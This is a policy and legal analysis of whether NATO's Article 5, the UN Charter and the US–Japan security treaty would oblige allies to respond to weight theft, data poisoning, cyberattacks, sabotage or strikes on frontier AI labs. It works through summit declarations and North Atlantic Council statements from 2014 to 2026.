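# Do Mutual Defense Treaties Cover Sabotage or Cyberattacks on an Ally's AI Labs?

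## What do the treaties promise, and what could an attack on an AI lab be?

In a mutual defense treaty, states promise to help one another if an outside power attacks one of them. The best known is the North Atlantic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in Washington in April 1949 to create NATO, now an alliance of 32 members. The United States has separate defense treaties with Japan and several other countries. Under most of these treaties, the duty to help begins with an "armed attack". The same phrase appears in the United Nations Charter of 1945, whose drafters had just lived through a war fought with tanks, ships and bombers.

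Frontier labs, the companies and institutes that train the most capable AI models, fit this picture badly because a hostile state could do one of them great harm without sending a soldier across a border, for instance by copying its files or paying someone to set fire to a building. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich call AI data centers likely targets for China and Russia, which may want to steal from them or sabotage them. Whether the victim country's allies would then owe it anything depends on the wording of the treaties and on what the attacker did.

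### The North Atlantic Treaty

Four of the fourteen articles in NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* determine most of what a member may ask for. Article 4, the least demanding of them, says the parties "will consult together whenever, in the opinion of any of them", something threatens a member's "territorial integrity, political independence or security". A member can request this on its own judgment, without having been attacked. The allies then discuss the threat in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, which includes every member and decides by consensus. Article 4 requires only consultation, but according to NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4*, the discussion can lead to joint action. In 2012, after Syrian shells killed five Turkish civilians, Turkey asked for Patriot missiles and the allies agreed to send them.

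*Как применялась 4-я статья устава НАТО*, from the Russian daily Kommersant, lists nine invocations of NATO's Article 4 as of late November 2026: five by Turkey, two by Poland, one by Estonia and one by a group of eight eastern members. All nine concerned war, terrorism or military incursions, not cyberattacks. But under the article's wording, a government could call a meeting over an AI lab simply because it believed that the theft of the lab's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) threatened its security.

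In Article 5, the parties agree to treat "an armed attack against one or more of them in Europe or North America" as an attack on all of them. Each ally must then assist the victim "forthwith" by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Under this wording, each ally judges for itself what is necessary. Sending a brigade would satisfy the clause, and so might sending intelligence or technicians, as long as the ally could reasonably connect the help with restoring security in the North Atlantic area. Doing nothing would be hard to reconcile with the text.

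The wording is deliberately loose because the negotiators disagreed. According to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5*, the Europeans wanted a guarantee that American forces would deploy automatically, and the United States declined to give one.

The treaty sets out no procedure for invoking Article 5. According to NATO, the duty to help arises when an ally has suffered an armed attack, which the other members must assess in good faith, and has requested or consented to collective help. A government could therefore choose to deal quietly with an attack on a lab, and its allies would have no duty to help under this article. If it did ask for help, the Council would meet at once. The Council works by consensus, so one reluctant member could block a joint declaration, but the other allies would still have a duty to help because NATO describes it as an individual obligation on each ally.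 A patron, meaning the stronger ally whose protection the others rely on (usually the United States), could act without waiting for all 32 members to agree.

Allies can struggle to agree on a response even when the weapon is conventional. Three Russian cruise missiles came down in southeastern Poland on 20 November 2026. Eleven days later, NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte conceded that members had no consensus on Polish calls to shoot such missiles down before they reached the border, according to the Associated Press report *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (ABC News, 2026). By then NATO had sent a surveillance plane, and its top commander was still considering what else to deploy.

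The allies have acted under Article 5 once. On 12 September 2001 the Council declared that the previous day's attacks on the United States would fall under the article if they were found to have been directed from abroad. After a briefing on the investigation, it confirmed on 2 October that the article applied, and two days later the allies agreed on eight measures. Most involved logistics and policing, including more intelligence sharing, blanket overflight clearances, access to ports and airfields, and better security for American facilities. Seven NATO radar aircraft, with 830 crew members from 13 countries, then helped patrol American skies until May 2002.

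The 2001 decision also makes it hard to argue that only a state's army can commit an armed attack. NATO now holds that the allies must assess each event on its own facts, that purely domestic terrorism does not count as one, and that a significant cyberattack may.

Article 6 defines an armed attack, for the purposes of Article 5, to include one "on the territory of any of the Parties in Europe or North America", on Turkey, or on members' islands in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer. It also includes attacks on members' forces, ships and aircraft in and around that area. The text doesn't distinguish between military and civilian sites, so the area includes a data center in Sweden but not one in the Persian Gulf, even if the owner is French or American. This limit could matter because Grunewald and Gershovich expect energy shortages, permitting and other constraints to push many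 new AI data centers out of the West.

Finally, under Article 11 the parties carry out the treaty "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes". In some countries parliament has to approve or at least discuss sending troops abroad, and Article 5 does not remove that step. A government could therefore accept that an ally's lab had suffered an armed attack and still have to win a vote at home before sending troops.

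Even before an attack, Article 3 commits members to "maintain and develop their individual and collective capacity to resist armed attack", which one could read as including the protection of places whose loss would weaken the alliance.

### The UN Charter

Mutual defense treaties depend on an exception to the United Nations Charter's ban on force. Article 2(4) forbids the "threat or use of force" against the territory or political independence of any state. Under Article 51, however, the Charter does not impair "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". Collective self-defense means that other states use force to help the victim. Without Article 51, an ally that bombed the attacker's airfields would be breaking Article 2(4), unless the Security Council had authorized the bombing.

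The two articles use different terms, "use of force" in one and "armed attack" in the other. Most states, and the International Court of Justice (the UN's court in The Hague), treat an armed attack as the gravest form of the use of force. A state can therefore suffer a use of force that is unlawful but too slight to be an armed attack. On the majority view, neither that state nor its allies may then respond with force. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty would not apply either. Lawyers say that such an act falls below the threshold, and whether an act reaches it depends mostly on how much harm the act does.

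Article 51 of the UN Charter gives states the right to defend one another against armed attack but doesn't require them to do so. A country may stay out when its neighbor is invaded. A defense treaty turns this right into an obligation among its members.

Both texts also require states to report acts of self-defense to the Security Council, and say those acts should end once the Council has taken the necessary measures. Russia and China can veto such measures as permanent members, so this limit would probably have little effect in a dispute with either of them.

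### The right to go to war and the rules for fighting one

Attacks on data centers raise two legal questions that people often confuse. The first is whether a state had the right to use force at all, which lawyers call *jus ad bellum*. Articles 2(4) and 51 of the UN Charter and Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty address this question. The second is what a state may do once fighting has begun, including which buildings it may hit, which is governed by *jus in bello*, the law of armed conflict. According to *Jus ad bellum and jus in bello*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, *jus in bello* binds all sides equally, regardless of who started the war or why. Otherwise each side would claim to be the victim and neither would apply the rules.

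Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, which analyzes the March 2026 drone strikes in the Gulf, deals only with the second question. The test for a military objective comes from Article 52(2) of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. On the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must presume that the object is civilian.

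A data center that stores intelligence or runs military AI would normally meet this test. One that only trained a model the army now runs elsewhere would not, because destroying it would no longer weaken the army. A contract between the owner and a defense ministry does not settle the matter, because the test depends on how the building itself is used.

None of this decides whether Article 5 applies. If a state at peace with France fired a missile at a French cluster running planning software for the French army, the strike would breach Article 2(4) despite the cluster's military work, and France could still ask its allies for help. If the two countries were already at war, the same cluster might be a lawful target. Bombing a wholly civilian lab would violate the law of armed conflict, but that does not prove that a lesser act against the lab was grave enough to be an armed attack.

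A missile strike would raise both questions at once. By Just Security's reasoning, Iran's bombardment itself began an armed conflict with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so the law of armed conflict covered the strikes on the data centers there.

### What a frontier lab consists of

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), which models how states compete over AI, lists the inputs that a rival could try to degrade: accelerators (the specialized chips that do the computing), electricity, water, data sets and skilled staff. A rival could also target the model weights that the lab produces. Training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, data and labor, but anyone who copies the weights has the model and can run it easily. Grunewald and Gershovich point out that weights are nonetheless unusually easy to defend because the files run to terabytes. Nobody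 can memorize them, as a spy might memorize an algorithm, and it is difficult to move them out unnoticed.

Training data is the text and other material from which a model learns, so changing the data can change the model. The cluster is the large group of linked chips used to train the model, and it is the part of a lab that most resembles a traditional target. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes data centers that draw hundreds of megawatts, need large volumes of cooling water, and stand at fixed, publicly known addresses. The densest racks of chips cannot run without liquid cooling. Damage to the power or water supply can therefore make a cluster fail even if nobody touches the chips.

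Staff and suppliers are easier to overlook as targets. Training new AI engineers is slow and expensive. Chips, cables and cooling equipment come from a long chain of companies in many countries, including China, and Grunewald and Gershovich worry that someone could tamper with a part before it reaches the building.

The clearest example in an allied country outside the United States is Mistral AI, a private company in Paris. It borrowed $830 million for a data center at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of the city, with 13,800 Nvidia chips and 44 megawatts of capacity, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center*. Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure* reports that the site will open in the second half of 2026 and that Mistral will use it both to train new models and to run existing ones. Mistral is also building in Sweden,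 and IO+'s *Why Mistral's $830M raise is a win for European autonomy* (2026) describes plans with Nvidia and MGX, a fund from the United Arab Emirates, for a 1.4-gigawatt campus in France before 2030.

Damage to these sites would affect far more than Mistral. The company has signed a three-year contract with the French armed forces, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL mobilise 705 millions d’euros pour son data center et avancerait*. Microsoft has committed to using part of Mistral's European computing capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, reports that the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and four large French and Spanish groups have bought several years' worth of capacity in advance.

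American sites are far larger. Project Rainier, which Amazon and Anthropic run at New Carlisle, Indiana, draws an estimated 751 megawatts, about seventeen times the figure for Bruyères-le-Châtel. OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts. To the other NATO members, these are also labs in an allied country. The allies have acted under Article 5 only once, in support of the United States, and an armed attack on Indiana would oblige France to assist, as the United States would have to if France were attacked.

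### The six cases

Six cases cover most of what a hostile foreign state, acting directly or through someone who works for it, could do to such a lab. They are numbered roughly from least to most physical harm.

1. Theft of model weights. A foreign service copies the weights and takes the copy away. The lab still has its model, and nothing in the building breaks. The harm is that a rival now has the model as well, without having paid to train it.

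2. Corruption of training data. The attacker alters the material from which a model learns, so that the finished model performs worse or misbehaves in ways that suit the attacker. The lab may not notice for months, and by then companies, hospitals or an army may depend on the model. Help Net Security describes this as a low-cost form of sabotage.

3. Wiping or disabling a lab's systems. The computers stop working or lose their contents, while the machines themselves stay sound. A lab with good backups might recover in days. One without them could lose months of training.

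4. A cyber operation that physically damages a cluster. The attacker works only through computer networks, yet chips, cooling equipment or electrical systems end up ruined. The lab has to buy and install new hardware, and an accident of this kind could injure or kill staff.

5. Arson or bombing by hired agents. People whom a foreign service has recruited, perhaps through middlemen and perhaps without knowing who pays them, burn or blow up part of a lab or the equipment that feeds it. The damage may be as great as a missile would cause. The police, however, will probably start by treating it as an ordinary crime.

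6. A drone or missile strike. A foreign state's forces hit the cluster from the air, as Iran's did with Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. The weapon tends to leave evidence of its origin. After the November 2026 incident, Polish prosecutors traced the missiles to a plant in Dubna, Russia.

A real operation could combine several of these. An intruder who had copied the weights might wipe the lab's systems on the way out, making the theft harder to reconstruct and adding a case 3 to a case 1. Some hostile moves fall outside the list. Clancy and Naugle count economic coercion among the ways to degrade a rival's AI, and a country that makes chips could cripple a foreign lab by refusing to sell it any. But states are generally free to choose their trading partners, and a refusal to sell involves no break-in or violence.

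## When has NATO said a cyberattack could trigger Article 5?

NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack on a member could lead the allies to invoke Article 5. Since 2016 it has said the same of hybrid attacks, which combine covert or deniable methods such as sabotage, hacking and disinformation. It has never said how severe either kind of attack would have to be. Its position is set out in a series of summit declarations, which the members' leaders adopt jointly and whose wording changes slightly over time. A government that wanted help after an attack on an AI lab would have to base its case on these declarations.

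### From Wales to Brussels, 2014 to 2021

NATO leaders first mentioned cyberattacks in a summit text at Prague in 2002, according to Prucková's *Cyber attacks and Article 5*, a note for the alliance's cyber defense research center in Tallinn. They did not connect cyberattacks with Article 5 until the Wales summit in September 2014. The *Wales Summit Declaration* called cyber defense "part of NATO's core task of collective defence" because the impact of a cyberattack "could be as harmful to modern societies as a conventional attack". The North Atlantic Council would decide "on a case-by-case basis" when a cyberattack led to invoking Article 5.

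Prucková points out that the leaders wrote about when a cyberattack would trigger Article 5, taking it for granted that one could. They left open how severe the attack would have to be. For the next seven years, according to Defense One's *When Does a 'Cyber Attack' Demand Retaliation?* (2021), analysts mostly assumed that it would have to be as destructive as a physical attack.

In the rest of the Wales paragraph, the leaders described NATO's basic duty in cyberspace as defending its own networks, and made each ally responsible for protecting national ones. They said allies should help one another "in accordance with the spirit of solidarity", a looser standard than Article 5's promise to assist. Until an attack on a private lab is grave enough to be an armed attack, then, the company and its government are mostly responsible for defending the lab.

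At Warsaw in July 2016, NATO leaders recognized cyberspace as a "domain of operations" that the alliance must defend "as effectively as it does in the air, on land, and at sea", as quoted by the news site Security Affairs. A domain is an area for which the alliance plans and trains, so the change affected military preparation more than the threshold for Article 5. Until then, NATO's top priority had been protecting its own systems, as the Estonian think tank ICDS noted in *NATO’s Cyber Defence after Warsaw* (2016), but members now gave priority to their national networks as well. In a separate Cyber Defence Pledge, the leaders tied protecting national networks to Article 3, the duty to build the capacity to resist attack. They did not say whether a private lab's network counts as a national one.

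According to Prucková, the Warsaw text is also one of those in which the allies said that hybrid warfare could lead them to invoke Article 5. That matters for labs because the cyber passages do not cover arson by someone hired to do it. The 2018 Brussels summit declaration kept the positions on both cyberattacks and hybrid warfare but set no threshold for either.

The leaders met in Brussels again in June 2021 and changed the cyber wording. NATO's *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (2021) repeats the case-by-case rule from Wales and adds a sentence about "cumulative" cyber activities. It drops the comparison with a conventional attack from the cyber paragraph and uses it for attacks in space instead. The leaders also wrote that the Council "could decide to invoke Article 5" over hybrid warfare, "as in the case of an armed attack". The safer reading of that last phrase is that some hybrid campaigns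 would be armed attacks. It could instead mean that the allies might treat hybrid warfare as an armed attack when it is not one, but Article 5 requires an armed attack, and a summit communiqué cannot amend the treaty.

In 2021, NATO leaders also said the targeted country had "primary responsibility" for responding to hybrid threats, but they offered NATO's help "at any stage", such as a team of advisers. After a suspicious fire destroyed a data center, a government could ask for such a team without first showing that the fire was an armed attack.

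### What the 2021 sentence commits the allies to

In the new sentence, the allies recognise that the impact of "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might, "in certain circumstances", amount to an armed attack. This was the first time they accepted that a series of lesser hacks could add up to one.

In the sentence about cumulative activities, the leaders used "recognise" to accept a possibility, without promising to act. They did promise action later in the same paragraph, where they wrote that they would, if necessary, "impose costs on those who harm us".

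The word "impact" puts the focus on an attack's harm rather than its method. If a hostile service wiped a lab's systems and set its training back by months, the allies would have an impact to assess. Theft of model weights is harder to classify, because the main harm is a rival's gain, and the leaders did not say whether that counts as an impact. They did promise in the communiqué to "safeguard our sensitive technologies", but in a passage on keeping the alliance's technological edge, well away from the paragraph that mentions armed attack.

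"Malicious" excludes accidents, such as a faulty update that crashes a cluster. "Significant" presumably excludes the routine probing that every large company's network endures.

"Cumulative" was the important addition, and NATO's press office told Defense One that the leaders had chosen it deliberately. The office reasoned that several low-impact incidents by the same threat actor can do as much harm as one destructive attack. Estonia's defense ministry added that long-running operations deserved the same treatment. On this reading, the allies could consider the damage as a whole if one foreign service corrupted a lab's training data in spring, wiped its storage in summer and disabled its cooling controls in autumn. They would treat these as separate incidents if a different country were behind each one. However, the same-actor condition comes from the press office and does not appear in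 the communiqué.

France and the United Kingdom had already endorsed the underlying legal idea, the accumulation of smaller attacks, in their own statements on international law. Defense One found it unclear why the other 28 members had agreed to the word or what each took it to mean. It raised questions that are still relevant to AI labs, including whether espionage that destroys nothing counts toward the total, whether attacks by ransomware gangs without state backing count, and whether incidents have to fall close together or the total keeps growing indefinitely.

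The 2021 phrase "cyber activities" is broader than "a cyber attack", the term in the Wales text, and could include quiet intrusions, but it is limited to cyberspace. If a foreign service hacked a lab and later paid someone to set fire to its substation, the 2021 sentence would cover only the hack. To count the two together, a government would have to rely on the paragraph about hybrid warfare.

The phrase "might, in certain circumstances" contains two hedges. The leaders were more direct about attacks in space, writing that these "could lead to the invocation of Article 5". The sentence about cyberattacks also doesn't specify who makes the judgment. Under the sentence before it, the Council decides whether to invoke Article 5, although each ally individually has the duty to assist.

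The sentence obliges no one to do anything. It does help a host government, because an ally that accepted it would find it hard to argue later that a string of hacks can never be an armed attack. But the ally could still say that the hacks on a particular lab were not serious enough. NATO's press office insisted that the new wording did not lower the threshold, arguing that NATO had never defined one and that any invocation would be a political decision. Defense One called this debatable, since much will depend on how members add up the incidents and which member first pushes for a precedent.

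A missile strike on a lab would need none of this, because it fits the words of the treaty as they stand.

### Did the later summits repeat it?

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, a NATO official repeated the 2021 sentence to Reuters almost word for word (Pearson and Landay 2022). The official declined to speculate on how serious a cyberattack would have to be to trigger Article 5, and said any response could include diplomatic and economic measures.

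That June, the allies shortened the formula in the Strategic Concept, the document that sets out NATO's main aims and tasks, and they used the shorter version again at Vilnius in July 2023. According to the security company SOCRadar, they said a "single or cumulative set" of hostile acts online might be grave enough to count as an armed attack and so lead them to invoke Article 5. They dropped the words "significant" and "in certain circumstances". "Single or cumulative" also makes clear that one large attack would be enough, which the 2021 wording had left in slight doubt. The allies would still have to decide whether an attack reached that level and whether to invoke the article. The Strategic Concept applies similar words to hybrid operations, without the awkward comparison in the 2021 communiqué. The 2024 Washington declaration repeated the sentence on hybrid operations.

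The next two summits did not repeat either sentence. At The Hague in June 2025, the leaders reaffirmed Article 5 in general terms and dealt with cyber defense mainly as a matter of spending. Under the new spending target, countries are to devote 1.5 percent of GDP to purposes that include critical infrastructure and cyber defense, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO vows defense spending boost, names Türkiye next summit host*. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, from July 2026, mentions "cyber assets" among the alliance's own military means and "hybrid threats" as part of the general security environment, but sets no threshold for either. It also says that "an attack on one is an attack on all", without the word "armed", but the omission means little because the phrase is a slogan and the treaty's wording governs.

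The omission has little legal effect. Neither declaration withdraws the earlier position, and the duty to assist comes from Article 5, which applies to an armed attack whether or not the latest summit text mentions cyberattacks. When the allies invoked Article 5 in 2001, no summit declaration had said that hijacking airliners could count as an armed attack.

The Ankara declaration's short length explains much of the omission. It has six clauses, while the Washington declaration had nearly forty, according to Dublin City University's *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (2026). Leaders who cut that much were probably not sending a message about cyberattacks in particular. They also left out the earlier statement that attacks in space could trigger Article 5.

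The omission may matter more in an argument between allies. All three texts with the word "cumulative" date from Joe Biden's presidency. Donald Trump joined the other leaders in adopting the hybrid warfare sentence in 2018, but neither of the declarations from his second term contains the cyber formula. An American official who did not want to act over a hacked lab in France could describe the formula as a predecessor's policy. France could answer that the alliance adopted it by consensus and has never withdrawn it. France would have the better argument, but Washington would decide whether to send any American help.

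The Ankara declaration mentions AI once, where the leaders say they are "adopting powerful AI models" and building a shared "warfighting cloud". It doesn't discuss the companies that make the models. But if allied forces come to depend on a model from a lab in Paris or San Francisco, the host government will find it easier to argue that an attack on the lab weakened the alliance's defenses.

### What the Council has said about actual attacks

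Between summits, the Council has responded to actual cyber campaigns with short statements. In a statement on the compromise of Microsoft Exchange, an email system, a few weeks after the 2021 summit, NATO acknowledged that Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had blamed China. In May 2025 the Council expressed solidarity with the Czech Republic after a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security hacked an unclassified foreign ministry network, "causing damage and disruption", according to NATO's *Statement of solidarity by the North Atlantic Council* (2025).

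The allies have used stronger language about Russia. In July 2025 NATO condemned Russian cyber activities as "a threat to Allied security". Estonia, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had recently blamed Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, for operations against several allies and Ukraine, and the Council also mentioned earlier German and Czech findings. It said attacks on critical infrastructure had caused harm across several sectors, which comes close to the cumulative harm the allies described in 2021. The Council did not mention Article 5 or armed attack, but the allies promised to respond "at a time and in a manner of our choosing".

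NATO's next such statement, *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026), came on 13 July 2026, five days after the Ankara summit. In the full text, which appears in HSToday's *NATO’s North Atlantic Council Condemns Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activities*, the allies take note of British and EU statements about Russia's links to cyber criminals, and of sanctions on people who help them. They call Russia's cyber activities "persistent" and say they have improved their arrangements for using cyber operations in NATO missions. As before, they call Russia's conduct a threat to allied security, promise to respond as they choose, and do not mention Article 5.

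In its clearest statement on sabotage, on 2 May 2024, the Council expressed deep concern about Russia's "intensifying campaign" on allied territory, conducted partly through proxies, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies deeply concerned about recent Russian hybrid operations on allied territory* (2024). The list of methods began with sabotage and acts of violence. Authorities had investigated and charged people over hostile state activity affecting seven members, including Estonia and the United Kingdom. The allies said they would act "individually and collectively", according to Ukrinform's *NATO says Russia's actions will not deter allies*. If a foreign intelligence service paid local criminals to burn down a data center, the Council would probably issue a similar statement first.

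"A threat to Allied security" is close to the language of Article 4, the consultation clause, and weaker than the language of Article 5. The wording shows that the allies can condemn a state by name and describe harm to critical infrastructure while keeping the matter outside Article 5. It doesn't prove that they judged each campaign too slight to be an armed attack, since the affected governments may never have asked for that judgment.

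NATO's statements depend on accusations by individual governments. In the 2021 communiqué, the leaders called attribution, the finding that a particular state is responsible, "a sovereign national prerogative". The Council then took up findings that those governments had made. If the government hosting an attacked lab would not name the attacker, the other 31 members would be unlikely to do so first.

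### How the Council would invoke Article 5

The allies have invoked Article 5 only once, and that case is a useful guide to what would happen after an attack on a lab. In September 2001, nobody doubted that the attacks on the United States were grave enough, and the only uncertainty was whether they had come from abroad. The Council made a conditional declaration and confirmed it twenty days later, which let the allies show support at once without committing themselves to an account of the facts that might turn out to be wrong. Prucková writes that the decision served to show solidarity with the United States and to enable it and the alliance to take further steps.

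The Council could use the same method if an AI cluster were burned or disabled. The host government would describe the damage and ask for help, and the Council would declare that Article 5 would apply if investigators found a foreign state behind the attack. Allies would lend experts and intelligence during the investigation. A cautious government might prefer this to an immediate demand for a final decision.

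The comparison is limited because in 2001 the Council had only one uncertain fact to settle. After an attack on a lab, it would probably have to settle at least two, namely who caused the damage and whether it was grave enough. If the case rested on the cumulative damage from a series of hacks, there would also be no obvious date for invoking Article 5. The host government would have to decide which hack made the total damage grave enough, and allies could reasonably ask why the previous one had not.

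An invocation can also last much longer than the crisis that prompted it. After the 2001 decision, the allies launched Operation Active Endeavour, a counterterrorism naval operation in the Mediterranean, and kept it under Article 5 until 2016. That year, NATO leaders at Warsaw announced that they had replaced it with Sea Guardian, a maritime security operation outside Article 5. A government wary of invoking Article 5 over an attack on a company's computers could cite the operation's fifteen years as a reason for caution.

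### Why the threshold is vague

NATO deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Jens Stoltenberg, its secretary general from 2014 to 2024, said that both the extent of the attack that would trigger Article 5 and the allies' response "must remain purposefully vague", according to Prucková. A spokesperson had earlier told reporters at the Wales summit that ambiguity could act as a deterrent, IBTimes UK's *Nato Summit 2014* (2014) reported.

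The argument is that an adversary would know from a published limit how much it could do safely. If NATO announced that only physical destruction counted, a hostile service would know it could steal a lab's weights, corrupt its data and wipe its systems without facing collective defense. If it does not know where the limit is, it may stop well short of what would make the allies act. Prucková adds that NATO would weaken its position by revealing its planned responses.

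Vague wording also makes agreement possible. When the allies adopted the word "cumulative", only some of them had endorsed accumulation in their own legal statements. More exact wording would have forced the rest to take a position, and the allies might not have agreed on any text.

Critics reply that uncertainty deters only an adversary that notices it and takes it seriously. Defense One doubted that NATO's adversaries understood or cared about the 2021 change, and called on leaders to make clearer statements. Kumar, Brown and colleagues argue in *NATO Self-Defense* that uncertainty also affects NATO itself, which struggles to deal with cyber aggression because nobody can say what counts as a cyber armed attack, especially when nothing physical breaks. Most of what a foreign intelligence service could do to a lab over a network would cause no physical damage.

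Critics can also point to the Council's own statements. The allies have responded to several cyber campaigns with condemnations, so Russia has good reason to think that hacking government networks and infrastructure at recent levels will not trigger Article 5. Ambiguity about the threshold still protects against worse attacks, such as one that destroyed a computing cluster. It offers little protection for model weights, because states have long stolen one another's secrets without anyone invoking a defense treaty.

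NATO can give examples of attacks that might trigger Article 5 without publishing a threshold, and to some extent it already has. According to Prucková, the alliance has acknowledged that attacks like those on Estonia in 2007, which disrupted services on a large scale, could lead it to invoke Article 5 today. It could say something similar about the destruction of a major computing cluster without specifying how many chips an attacker would have to ruin. A host government could also announce on its own what kinds of damage to its labs it would bring before the Council. The other allies would not be bound to agree with it, but an attacker would at least know that the government would raise the question.

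## What do the US–Japan declaration of 2019 and other alliances say?

In April 2019, the United States and Japan declared that a cyberattack could count as an armed attack under their defense treaty. Few other alliances outside NATO have made so direct a statement. Some pacts, like the North Atlantic Treaty, apply to an "armed attack", and others to an "aggression". Their obligations range from meeting with the other members to helping with every means available. A lab's protection therefore depends partly on which country it is in.

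### Article V of the US–Japan treaty

In Article V of the *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security* (1960), the United States and Japan each accept that an armed attack on either country in territories "under the administration of Japan" would endanger its own security. Each promises to "act to meet the common danger" in line with its "constitutional provisions and processes".

This obligation is lopsided. The United States would have to act if a foreign power bombed a computing cluster in Osaka, but Japan would have no duty under Article V if the cluster were in Indiana. France would, under the North Atlantic Treaty. Japan contributes mainly by letting American forces use bases on its soil.

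The word "administration" matters most for the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. American officials have repeatedly confirmed that Article V applies there. The word makes no difference for a lab on the Japanese mainland, but the location of the lab's computers might. If a Tokyo company trained its model in a rented data center in another country, an attack on that building would fall outside the treaty area. Japan would have to argue that the attack was really on Japan because the company and the harm were there, and Article V doesn't settle whether that argument is right.

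"Either Party" also covers American forces in Japan, which had 78 facilities and sites in March 2019, according to *Legal Framework of Japan's Self-Defense with the United States* (2020). An attack on one of these sites could count as an attack on Japanese territory, giving Japan a right of individual self-defense as well. If a hostile operation cut power to both a lab and a nearby American base, Washington would find it harder to treat the matter as Japan's alone.

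The US–Japan treaty's promise to act is looser than NATO's. Its Article V doesn't require either country to act "forthwith", mention using armed force, or make an attack on one an attack on both. American governments have partly made up for this by often stating that they would defend Japan with their full range of capabilities, including nuclear weapons. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement on the June 2026 Japan-U.S. Extended Deterrence Dialogue* (2026) repeats that commitment.

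Two other parts of the 1960 agreement could matter after an attack on a lab. Under Article IV, either government can ask for consultations whenever "the security of Japan" is threatened, so Japan could raise the theft of model weights without calling it an armed attack. In notes the two governments exchanged the day they signed the treaty, the United States also agreed to consult Japan before using bases there for combat operations, except for operations under Article V. American forces could therefore strike back from those bases without consulting Japan first only if the destruction of a Japanese lab counted as an armed attack.

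### What the ministers declared in 2019

The US and Japanese foreign and defense ministers meet as the Security Consultative Committee, or "2+2". Their 2017 statement promised only "consultations on serious cyber issues". In Washington on 19 April 2019, they went further and affirmed that international law applies in cyberspace and that a cyberattack "could, in certain circumstances, constitute an armed attack for the purposes of Article V" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Joint Statement of the Security Consultative Committee*, 2019). They would decide when a cyberattack qualified "on a case-by-case basis, and through close consultations", as they would for any other threat.

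The statement put on record that both parties read the treaty the same way, without amending it. The treaty does not mention weapons, so it never excluded cyberattacks. Lawyers give weight to what the parties to a treaty later agree it means, and the United States and Japan are the only parties to this one. Tokyo had reportedly been pressing for the commitment, according to Glosserman (2019) in *2+2 Meeting Hits (Almost) All the Right Notes*. It brought the alliance into line with NATO, which had taken this position in 2014. Takeshi Iwaya, then Japan's defense minister, called the agreement "significant from the perspective of deterrence", as The Diplomat reported.

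The US–Japan statement is in one respect more precise than NATO's Wales declaration. The Wales declaration covers when a cyberattack would lead NATO to invoke Article 5, while the US–Japan statement covers when a cyberattack would be an armed attack, so nobody can read it as a promise to act on something less. The decision also rests with two governments instead of 32. Japan would not have to persuade a reluctant third ally, but if the United States disagreed with its assessment, Japan would have nobody else in the alliance to turn to.

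In the same paragraph, the ministers emphasized "as a matter of priority" that each nation is responsible for developing the means to protect its own networks and critical infrastructure. NATO's leaders had divided responsibility the same way at their Wales summit. Glosserman thought this was a weak point for Japan. He wrote that about 6,000 Americans defended their country against cyberattacks, compared with 150 people on the cyber defense team of Japan's Self-Defense Forces. He also doubted that Japanese law allowed the team to enter an enemy's systems before an attack, though Japan has since passed a law on active cyber defense.

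The ministers gave no threshold or examples. They also did not say whether several smaller attacks could together amount to an armed attack, a possibility NATO's leaders accepted two years later. Tokyo could still make that argument about attacks on a Japanese lab, but it could not cite the 2019 statement in support. The statement also has no counterpart to NATO's sentence on hybrid warfare. A fire that a foreign intelligence service paid someone to start could still be an armed attack under Article V of the US–Japan treaty, but the ministers offered no guidance on such cases.

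Michael MacArthur Bosack, a former official at the headquarters of American forces in Japan, called the statement "transformative" in The Japan Times but warned that it would not mean much without further work. He wanted the two governments to settle what scale and type of cyberattack would be enough, and how sure they had to be about who was responsible. The Diplomat reported that Takahisa Kawaguchi, a researcher at a Japanese risk consultancy, expected the question of responsibility to end in a political decision because nobody could identify the attacker quickly. Both problems are worse for AI labs. An intrusion may be discovered months after it happened, when ministers would be consulting about an attack that was already over.

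### Have later US–Japan statements repeated it?

The main US–Japan statements since 2019 do not repeat the 2019 sentence in their passages on cyberspace, but they do not withdraw it either. In March 2021 the ministers only listed cyberspace among the important domains, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Joint Statement of the U.S.-Japan Security Consultative Committee (2+2)* (2021). Ten months later they called "joint responses to the full range of cyber threats" an alliance imperative, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement of the Security Consultative Committee ("2+2")* (2022). That phrase covers more than the 2019 sentence because it includes intrusions far too small to be armed attacks, but it does not commit either country to any particular response.

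The closest the United States and Japan came to repeating the 2019 declaration was a January 2023 statement about space. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement of the Security Consultative Committee ("2+2")* (2023), the ministers affirmed that attacks to, from or within space could lead to the invocation of Article V. They used almost the same wording as in 2019, including the references to particular circumstances, case-by-case decisions and close consultations, which suggests that officials did not consider the cyber sentence a mistake. The 2023 statement also gives a Japanese lab that relies on satellite links some cover if the satellites are attacked.

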